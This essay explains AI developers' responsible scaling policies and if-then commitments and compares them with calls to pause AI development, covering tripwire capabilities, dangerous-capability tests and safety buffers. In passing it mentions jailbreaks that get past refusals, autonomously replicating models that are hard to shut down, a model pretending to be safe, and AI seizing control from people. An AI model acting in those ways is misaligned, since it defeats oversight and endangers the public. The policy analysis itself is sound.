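# Responsible scaling policies and if-then commitments as an alternative to pausing AI development

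## The two proposals of 2023 and the terms they use

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published document in which an AI developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. It is one kind of if-then commitment, which takes the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place" and requires the developer to delay if they are not. The first RSP was published in September 2023. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to halt the training of their most powerful models at once. Supporters of both proposals feared that developers were building systems faster than anyone was learning to control them. They disagreed about whether developers should stop immediately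 or only after a test had shown danger.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped design the RSP and spent months persuading companies to adopt it. But he also said publicly that he would have paused AI development immediately if the decision had been his.

### Scaling, weights and gains after training

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude consists of a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them to turn one text into another. Developers train the model by having many specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. They don't write its abilities in by hand, and they learn what a new model can do mostly by trying it out.

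Scaling a model usually means training a bigger one with more computing power and data. Both 2023 proposals use the word more broadly. The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (2023) counts any broad increase in a system's capabilities as scaling, whether it comes from more computing power or better algorithms. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the general idea of an RSP, also counts improved tools, prompts and fine-tuning. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. By METR's definition, a company that keeps making its existing models more capable is scaling even if it trains no larger ones.

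Such gains can be large. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, used the term "post-training enhancements" for advances that get more out of an existing model without another expensive training run. A developer can fine-tune the model (train it briefly on selected examples), connect it to outside tools, or prompt it to reason in steps before it answers. A safety test therefore measures a model together with the techniques available at the time, and the same model may do more a year later. Anthropic tried to allow for this with a margin in its thresholds, treating a model as having a dangerous capability if post-training work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring that capability out.

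The same fact makes theft of the weights serious. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. Karnofsky pointed out that a stolen model that seems harmless might become dangerous later through post-training enhancements, and he concluded that training models even slightly bigger than those of 2023 added to the risk. Anthropic accordingly separated deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing one. Blocking harmful requests helps with deployment risks, but it does not protect against misuse of stolen weights.

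### Which harms count as catastrophic

Anthropic limited its policy to large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a measure of scale, and said the worst cases could go well beyond this. It left out slower social processes in which AI plays only an indirect part, and dealt with misinformation and bias elsewhere. The company named misuse and autonomy as two sources of catastrophe. Someone might misuse a model to get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model that can spread and act by itself might also behave in ways that neither its designers nor its users intended.

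A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something of this kind. For misuse, Anthropic proposed to compare the help a person gets from the model with what the same person could get from search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison. Including them would have let each developer excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. In 2023, Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the danger much.

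A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for autonomy if it succeeded on half of a list of tasks that a program would need to master to gather resources and survive on its own. METR, which advised on these tests, called the underlying ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and feared that criminals or hostile states could use it to build a new kind of computer worm that was adaptable and hard to shut down. Anthropic had not yet set a numerical threshold for the biological tests, which it called fundamentally difficult, and it acknowledged that disagreements remained about which threats to test for.

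Karnofsky's main worry was a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what people intended, which is a larger harm than the yardstick of thousands of deaths. METR's essay also covers risks this severe. According to the essay, sufficient protections were very far off for AI that could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so speed everything up, and an RSP might commit its developer to an indefinite pause in such cases.

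### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

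According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the open letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Bengio signed the letter, which eventually received 31,810 signatures.

"More powerful than GPT-4" is a vague boundary, and the institute suggested defining it by the total amount of computation in a training run, which it argued most researchers accept as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is. A pause could then apply to runs above some threshold, while existing products stayed on the market and most AI research continued. Such a rule would restrict scaling in the narrow sense but would not restrict post-training enhancements.

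During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols had to be strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments were to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and decide who is liable for harm. The institute conceded that the governments' work would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would help gather the political will for it. It rejected the objection that other countries would catch up, arguing that six months was too short for that. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules for them at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

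No laboratory or government carried out the pause. In September 2025 the institute published another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The 2023 letter had set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it.

### The first responsible scaling policy

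Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR published its general description on 26 September. But Anthropic wrote in its policy that it was following a framework that METR and the researcher Paul Christiano were already developing. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

Anthropic built its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections matched to levels of capability and modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. ASL-3, with stricter security and controls on use, would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. The company promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build models faster than it could protect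 them. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to apply within a year or two, and activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

Rules for the higher ASLs were hard to write because they covered systems nobody had built, whereas biosafety levels cover germs that scientists can already study. Anthropic likened writing them to building an aeroplane in flight. It therefore defined only the next level in detail and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. The company planned from the start to revise the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight further versions between October 2024 and July 2026, including version 3.0 of February 2026, in which the company gave up its pause commitment.

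METR thought that wide adoption of good RSPs would considerably reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but it expected voluntary commitments to fall short. Some readers worried that its essay would make RSPs look like a good replacement for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. After this, in October 2023, METR revised the text to say that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". So METR offered RSPs as something companies could do straight away and as practice for later rules, not as something better than a well-enforced global halt.

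### Karnofsky's roles and interests

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In February 2023, a month before the open letter, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would take leave from running the organisation from 8 March to explore direct work on AI safety. He meant to begin with safety standards, which would document the expectation that laboratories not build or release systems that tests showed to be too risky. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later.

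That July Karnofsky stepped down permanently as co-chief executive and became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). On 29 April 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end the confusion about his role in it, though he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Anthropic had not announced the hire when Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it the next month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, but it confirmed to them that he was working on its RSP. By his own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he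 had already been advising Anthropic on the policy since about a year after its adoption, and he later led the 2026 revision.

Karnofsky began *We're Not Ready* by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When he moved to Carnegie, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from an AI pause and asked what he was doing about the conflict of interest. He answered that the conflict was significant and was not going away. His wife had no immediate plan to give up all her shares, which carried voting rights, and he thought selling them would change little while he remained married to the company's president. He added that almost all the measures he argued for would lower the value of those shares, if they affected it at all.

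This last point is weaker than it looks, because an RSP can cost Anthropic something compared with having no rules and still cost it far less than an immediate halt. Karnofsky's financial interest therefore does favor the proposal he chose. The sums have also grown. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, October 2026) described nearly equal stakes for all seven founders, including Amodei, and their promise to give most of the money away. Karnofsky asked people to weigh the conflict for themselves and to consider his arguments on their merits.

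### The puzzle

In October 2023 Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on roughly the path they were then following. He saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world radically, would arrive within a few years. In that case he thought it unrealistic to expect adequate protections in time. Good enough information security might take years to build. The necessary advances in alignment, the science of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had no timetable and might not come even within decades.

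Karnofsky said that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. He thought at least some people should be campaigning for one, and he did not want anyone to mistake his own silence for opposition. But he worked on RSPs, under which companies continue development until a test result requires them to stop, and he called them a compromise with people who see the risks differently. He also thought regulation would be necessary in addition to RSPs and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies impose on themselves.

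He did not campaign for a pause himself because he feared that people who asked for a full, global pause might get a partial one instead. He was unsure whether some partial versions would be better than no pause at all.

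## Immediate, partial and conditional pauses

A pause in AI development is defined by what starts it, what it covers, who enforces it and what ends it. An immediate pause starts now, while a conditional pause starts only when a condition agreed in advance is met. A partial pause covers only some countries, companies or routes to more capable AI, and can be immediate or conditional.

These kinds of pause overlap. The open letter of March 2023 called for an immediate pause that was also partial, because it covered only large training runs. The conditional pause in Anthropic's first RSP was partial too, since it bound only one company. Some of Karnofsky's worries about partial pauses therefore apply to the policies he promoted.

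Companies can enforce a pause on themselves, a government can impose one on the companies in its territory, or several governments can agree on one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the most centralised version, a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a set amount of computation. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates the authority that orders a pause from the auditors who check it. The auditors could be civil servants, independent firms, rival companies or whistleblowers. The simplest order the group proposes would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data for later and make their models cheaper to run.

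A pause differs from a permanent ban in having an end date or a condition for ending. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for cooperation between the United States and China, has both. In its timetable, as summarised by Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, halt development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. If nobody can solve alignment, the pause would in practice be a permanent ban.

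Unlike a pause, a slowdown lets training continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

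### The pause Karnofsky would have chosen

The global pause that Karnofsky described in *We're Not Ready* would use regulation to stop all work on making AI more capable in general, including by scaling up language models. It would also stop further production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips, and research on algorithms that could contribute significantly to general capabilities. People could still improve AI for narrow purposes such as search, or make models harder to trick into harmful answers. Karnofsky conceded that no policy could perfectly separate the banned work from the permitted work.

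The pause would end when it was clear how to take a further step with negligible risk of catastrophe. Developers would take that step, then stop again before the risk rose above negligible. Karnofsky thought the right course might be decades or more of pauses alternating with small increases in scale. Each increase would require a science of AI good enough to detect early signs of dangerous capabilities for which protections were not ready.

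Stopping hardware production would be expensive. One reader of the post replied that a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, and doubted that the public would support it. Another answered that the damage would depend on the details, since governments could ask chipmakers to build monitoring into their products, which would give them new work.

Karnofsky had not favored a pause a few years earlier, but by 2023 he saw even slightly larger models as a risk. He also thought researchers could learn a huge amount from existing models, so they would have useful work to do during a pause. Amodei later wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone significantly. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September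 2026, he considered the current models an almost endless source of insight and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Critics of a pause had made a related argument in September 2023, during a week-long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that alignment research had achieved little before 2020 because researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on, and that a pause would bring back those conditions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers could still have experimented on GPT-4 during a 2023 pause. Losing access to later models would have been a real setback, but it would not have returned them to pure theory.

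### How a partial pause could raise the risk

Karnofsky listed four partial pauses that worried him. In one, some countries would pause and many researchers would move to countries that had not. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to be the ones who left, and added that they might not need to relocate if they could work remotely. She also expected other governments to invest heavily to try to overtake the countries that had paused.

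A country in the lead would have some time before this happened. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American developers were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies get much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America, and a halt would reduce the supply of both. In Gan's mathematical model of this effect, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, but has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate, so it shows how such a delay could arise but does not confirm its length.

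The second partial pause is a temporary ban on large training runs that does not restrict improvements to hardware, algorithms or post-training enhancements. Karnofsky described three ways such a ban might fail: developers might find a way of scaling that the law did not cover, governments might accept protections that looked attractive but were insufficient, or the public might decide that the people who asked for the pause had "cried wolf". Developers could then apply several years of better chips and methods all at once. Karnofsky feared that progress would be much faster than if nobody had paused, with a more intense international race.

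He also worried about rules so full of loopholes that compliance would depend on each company's honour. Under such rules, people who took the risks seriously would leave AI development while others raced ahead, and capabilities would advance even further relative to protections. The same could happen with no regulation at all, or with misdirected rules that restricted the release of models but not their training. A pause that only cautious developers observe leaves less cautious ones to build the most powerful systems, and may do little to delay those systems.

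### Whether progress would catch up after a pause

Participants in the debate used the term "overhang" for the unused potential that builds up during a pause. Belrose estimated its size from the performance per dollar of graphics chips, which had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the government lifted the pause suddenly, capabilities would jump, and researchers would have little time to notice and correct misbehaviour in a new system. Lifting it gradually would help, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage this well.

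Algorithms might improve during a pause too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of language models that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power went into developing each. Half would still have been possible under a cap of either the computation used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

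*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that seems to point the other way. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A cap on the size of training runs would have kept developers from getting much of this benefit.

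But the two findings are compatible, and together they make catching up more plausible. Researchers may discover a method on small machines even though it helps only on large ones. During a cap, such methods would accumulate with little visible effect, and their benefits would arrive together when the cap ended.

History gives less support to the idea. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and unusually fast growth followed. It found one, the land speed record. The record stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and rose rapidly from 1963, when drivers first set records in cars with jet engines developed for aircraft, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Progress in optical cables also stopped and then caught up,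 but for technical reasons.

AI Impacts suggested several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Biologists, for example, replaced their recombinant DNA moratorium with guidelines stricter than the rules before it. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and the investors may return sooner. Finally, AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so stopping AI development would probably slow chip development too.

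The search is only partly reassuring because it included few real tests of the idea. Most of the technologies in it were never banned. The argument about chips is also weaker for a pause that lets companies keep selling access to their existing models, since they would still need chips to run them. AI Impacts itself considered an overhang plausible, though not the most likely result of a pause.

Even if developers did catch up, the pause might still have reduced the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, a laboratory's capacity for research doubles every year as its computing power grows, so the total research it can do by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Finishing requires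 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units of research. A laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months loses 2^(12/12) − 1, or one unit. It therefore finishes when the total it could have done without pausing reaches 2.83 units, which happens after about 23 months, only about five months later than at full speed.

Gan's calculation assumed that researchers learned nothing about safety during the pause. The risk of catastrophe still fell from 75% by almost five percentage points, because the laboratory spent the extra time with a fairly safe model and then passed more quickly through the dangerous stages. A pause that started after about month 13 raised the risk, because the laboratory was waiting while using a dangerous model. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that moving through a stage twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger. If danger grows faster than speed, catching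 up after the pause could increase the total risk. The 75% starting figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how danger depends on speed.

Growing computing power can also weaken an agreement during a pause. In Gan's other model, *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause together and each watches the other for secret development. As they acquire more chips, a country that cheats can catch up faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but under six months two years later. With Gan's illustrative costs, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause would last five years. These results support Karnofsky's decision to include hardware in his global pause, and they also show how much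 a pause that left hardware out would depend on cheap and reliable inspections.

### Karnofsky's two test cases

In *We’re Not Ready*, Karnofsky imagined two simple cases of a partial pause and gave his verdict on each.

| | A law passed by the US Congress | A US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The law; no test result needed | The order; no test result needed |
| What it covers | Training runs larger than those of the best existing models | Scaling, with no effect on hardware or algorithms |
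| Who enforces it | The US government, perhaps weakly at first | The US government, unevenly |
| What ends it | A convincing scientific way to limit the risks | Probably the next change of party in power |
| Karnofsky's verdict | Probably good | Bad |

The law and the order are both immediate, partial pauses. Like the order, the law would leave hardware, algorithms and post-training enhancements alone, and it might begin without any international enforcement. Karnofsky preferred the law because it would have broad, though not necessarily overwhelming, public support, and he thought it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He hoped that stronger enforcement, foreign cooperation and better protections would follow. The order would probably end with a change of government, whether or not anyone had learned to control AI by then. Developers would then have better chips and algorithms,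 and possibly no better protections, which is when catching up is most dangerous.

Karnofsky said he had very low confidence in his verdict on the law and could easily change his mind, and he called his verdict on the order a guess. The favorable verdict depends mostly on the political forecast that a national pause with real support would grow into something wider. Participants in the forum debate disagreed about this forecast. One contributor complained that critics were attacking a proposal nobody had made, a temporary national pause with nothing to follow it, when the real aim was to keep a pause in place until countries could agree on international rules. Belrose thought a worldwide agreement so unlikely that people should judge a national pause on the assumption that it would remain national. She also opposed a global pause because she feared that the institutions needed to enforce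 it could lead to permanent tyranny.

The AI Futures Project was more hopeful in 2026, arguing that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe. If China did not follow and came close to overtaking the United States, the project argued, the United States could speed up again. That option limits the potential loss from a failed national pause, but it also means that a rival's progress could end the pause before anyone had made AI safe.

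### Who has to prove what

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP, argued in October 2023 that "RSPs are pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who asks for a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some idea of what would make it safe to resume. He suggested that they write this condition into an RSP and campaign for companies and governments to adopt it. He thought this would give officials a specific rule to enact, which a general demand for a pause did not. Even someone who wanted a complete stop could propose an RSP with conditions that were essentially impossible to meet.

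Hubinger wanted governments to make RSPs mandatory. Under his plan, companies would at first test their models for dangerous capabilities and keep scaling if they found none. For models that might be able to seize control from people, he wanted RSPs to state that nobody yet knew what would count as proof of safety. Companies could scale further only after researchers understood the inner workings of these models well enough to rule out, for example, that a model was pretending to be safe.

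Another participant in the forum debate also preferred a conditional pause to an immediate one. This participant expected a later pause to attract wider support and give researchers stronger models to study, and thought clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments to maintain it for longer. An immediate pause, however, would be simpler to explain, harder to manipulate and less likely to start too late.

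One reader defended the open letter in a reply to Hubinger, saying that its request was not based on any particular capability. Its purpose was to stop a race to build ever larger systems without reasonable assurances of safety, and such a pause should end only after someone had shown that the danger was gone. The reader disliked the assumption in RSPs that a pause would be temporary, because it might be impossible to make the next generation of models safe. The reader also argued that developers should have to convince outside organisations that scaling is safe before they continue, because a company that decides for itself when to resume is under the same commercial pressure that made it hurry.

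The two sides could agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose both accept the rule "do not build a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections are in place", and tests of the next model are inconclusive. The company may go ahead if development continues until a test shows danger, but not if development must stop until the company shows safety. Anthropic's RSP reduced this difference by including a safety margin in its tests, but a margin helps only if the tests measure the right thing.

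Karnofsky's ideal pause would last until a further step clearly carries negligible risk, so it puts the burden of proof on developers, as the letter's defender wanted. The RSPs he promoted instead presume that development may continue. Hubinger's plan starts with that presumption and shifts the burden to developers when models become capable of taking over. He and the letter's defender therefore disagree partly about timing, since the defender thought developers might already be unable to make the next models safe.

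Who judges the evidence also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under this conditional pause, the company itself decides whether the condition is met. In the same essay, he proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, which would give outsiders some of the evidence they need to challenge such a decision.

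A rule can still be lax when outsiders make the final judgement. The AI Futures Project favored a system in which independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government sets a maximum. In its worked example, the limit was roughly a 1% chance per company per month of AI irreversibly taking power from humanity, which came to about 40% for three companies over the whole period. The group chose this level because it thought the United States could not set a much lower limit on its own and still stay ahead of China.

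## How an if-then commitment works

A developer that adopts an if-then commitment must decide in advance which capability would make its protections inadequate, how it would detect that capability, and what it would then do. METR divided this into five components. *Limits* are the observations that would show that further scaling is, or might be, unsafe. *Protections* are the measures needed to contain the risk. *Evaluation* is the procedure for catching early warning signs. *Response* is what the developer does if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot be improved quickly enough. METR wanted developers to be ready to pause further work on capabilities and to treat any dangerous model they already had with suitable caution. *Accountability* covers how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its promises, criticise the policy, and notice hasty or unexplained changes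 to it.

Karnofsky worked through one risk in detail in a September 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper. He wrote his own example of a commitment instead of copying a company's so that he could leave out the commercial and legal considerations that affect corporate policies. He also assumed, for the sake of the example, that the commitment's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

### A model that could give weapons advice

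Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass killing, and fewer still want to. Karnofsky cited congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus whose genome is public. An AI model as good as a human adviser in this field would give expert help to anyone who could use it. The number of possible attackers could then grow a lot, even if nobody invented a new weapon.

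The "if" part names a tripwire capability, which triggers the required mitigations if an AI model has it. In Karnofsky's example, this is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise or experience in the field. He suggested that a chance of success above 10% would count as substantial. He did not specify the level of damage, but mentioned COVID-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, for comparison.

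These numbers are illustrative, and changing any of them would move the tripwire. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of an RSP, described a user with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university biology course. That user needs less help than a complete beginner, so a less capable model could reach OpenAI's threshold.

The "then" part of Karnofsky's commitment requires two mitigations. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting this advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

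In 2024, it was hard to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests or to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Developers trained their models to refuse such requests, but users could "jailbreak" them, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their rules. Nobody knew how to make refusals reliable without making a model refuse nearly everything. A developer could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, but it might not find all of it, and removing it might make the model worse at ordinary biology and chemistry. If the developer found after training that it had missed something, it would have to repeat an expensive training run.

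A developer must not deploy, or even store, a model with the tripwire capability until it can provide the two mitigations. The developer therefore cannot safely wait until a model is finished to test its capabilities. Karnofsky concluded that the developer would probably have to pause further development once tests gave warning signs that the tripwire was near.

METR's bioweapons example, written a year earlier, would require a developer that could not prevent misuse to stop using the model, even internally. It was milder than Karnofsky's version on security. A developer that could not secure the weights would only have to protect them as well as possible and build no more such models until its security improved. Karnofsky's version, read literally, would require the developer to delete the model, which would remove the risk of theft but also destroy a very expensive product.

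The burden of complying also depends on the size of the company. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who was METR's policy director, recalled being told that meeting the security requirements might take the whole team away from research at a developer with around 30 employees. Such a company could have to pause even if it knew exactly how to build the required protections.

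Companies differed in whether they fixed both the trigger and the response in advance. OpenAI's framework barred it from deploying a model whose risk remained "high" after mitigations, and from further developing one whose risk remained "critical". The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, named dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose mitigations case by case. The company said it would pause or take other precautions if suitable mitigations were not ready. A company that decides which mitigations are suitable only after it has built the model can more easily choose convenient ones.

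### From an ideal experiment to quick tests

The most informative test for Karnofsky's tripwire would be an experiment that nobody could run. Researchers would recruit people who fit his description, give them basic equipment and access to the model, and ask them to produce and release a weapon. A control group would have search engines and textbooks but no model. The researchers would check whether the first group succeeded reasonably often and whether it did better than the second. The comparison matters because if people did equally well without the model, restricting it would not reduce the danger.

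Karnofsky described three kinds of more practical test:

- **Laboratory studies with harmless substitutes.** Participants attempt tasks that are as difficult as parts of the real work but involve nothing dangerous. These studies are still slow and expensive.
- **Studies in which a human expert plays the AI.** Some participants can exchange messages with an expert, and others cannot. The results say nothing about any particular model, but they show where expert advice helps most and whether remote advice is enough to create the risk at all. Researchers can also turn the conversations into automated tests by giving a model the participants' questions and comparing its answers with the expert's.
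- **Question sets.** The model answers questions about biology or chemistry, or helps a person answer them. These tests are quick and cheap, and in 2024 they were the most common kind.

A simple test is useful because it is easier than the real task, so failing it is evidence that a model is far from the tripwire. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about biology is very unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through a long biological project. A model that answers them well may still be unable to guide the beginner, so passing the test does not show whether the model has reached the tripwire.

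*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) applies this reasoning to several tests. The UK AI Safety Institute found that leading models did as well on a hard biology test as doctoral students who could look things up. The research organisation FutureHouse found that models were much worse than such researchers at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. A company could therefore argue that its model was still not a useful adviser. If a later model passed the second test too, a sceptic could reply that a beginner might not know what to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to follow its advice.

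When a model passes a test, companies respond by writing a harder one. Righetti feared that a model might eventually pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause. Open Philanthropy similarly said, when it invited proposals for better evaluations, that it wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk as well as rule one out.

In a second Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Success would still not prove that the model had the tripwire capability, because a controlled test differs from real-world conditions. But there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thought the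 developer should assume a strong possibility that it did and act accordingly. Designers could work backwards from a limit eval to cheaper tests that a model would have to pass first.

Righetti's version was a large randomised trial in which non-experts would try to produce a relatively harmless virus. Each would have $50,000 and three months, and half would have an AI mentor. He acknowledged that people might still disagree about the result, since nobody had settled whether a success rate of 5% or 50% would justify drastic action. Karnofsky's 10% is one possible answer, but it would work as a commitment only if a developer adopted it before seeing the results.

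### Best performance and the safety buffer

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers used good prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get its best performance. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to give skilled researchers enough time and resources for this process, called elicitation. OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question and stripped of safeguards.

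Testers can underestimate a model's abilities without meaning to. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the model did worse than its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out the newer model's full ability. Testers can also overestimate a model, because it may have memorised similar problems from its training data. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions and answers off the public web.

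Even careful elicitation cannot prove that nobody will ever get more capability out of a model. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) considered this a fundamental limitation of existing methods. Anthropic conceded in its first RSP that no one could put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty with a safety buffer, which triggers the mitigations when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. A buffer also helps because a model may gain new capabilities between tests. Anthropic's first RSP required tests each time a model's effective compute (its training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. Anthropic aimed to set the warning point at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

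Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of T. Its tests should give a warning from T/6 onwards. In the worst case, the company tests the model just below T/6, gets no warning, and trains it to almost four times that level before testing it again. The model is then at about 0.67T, still below the danger point, and the second test should give a warning, so the company could stop there and prepare its protections. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could reach about 1.33T, past the danger point, before the next test.

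The calculation assumes that danger grows predictably with effective compute, and a sudden jump in ability could use up the whole buffer. A wider buffer would protect better against such jumps but would stop more safe models. METR worried about this too, and wanted tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Post-training enhancements can also make a test result out of date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that the policies it compared called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

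### Checking the protections and the developer

A developer also needs evidence that its mitigations work. For deployment, it can ask a "red team", which may come from outside the company, to try to get dangerous help from the model, and approve the protections only if the team fails. That failure is reassuring only if the team is at least as skilled and persistent as the people who might attack the model later.

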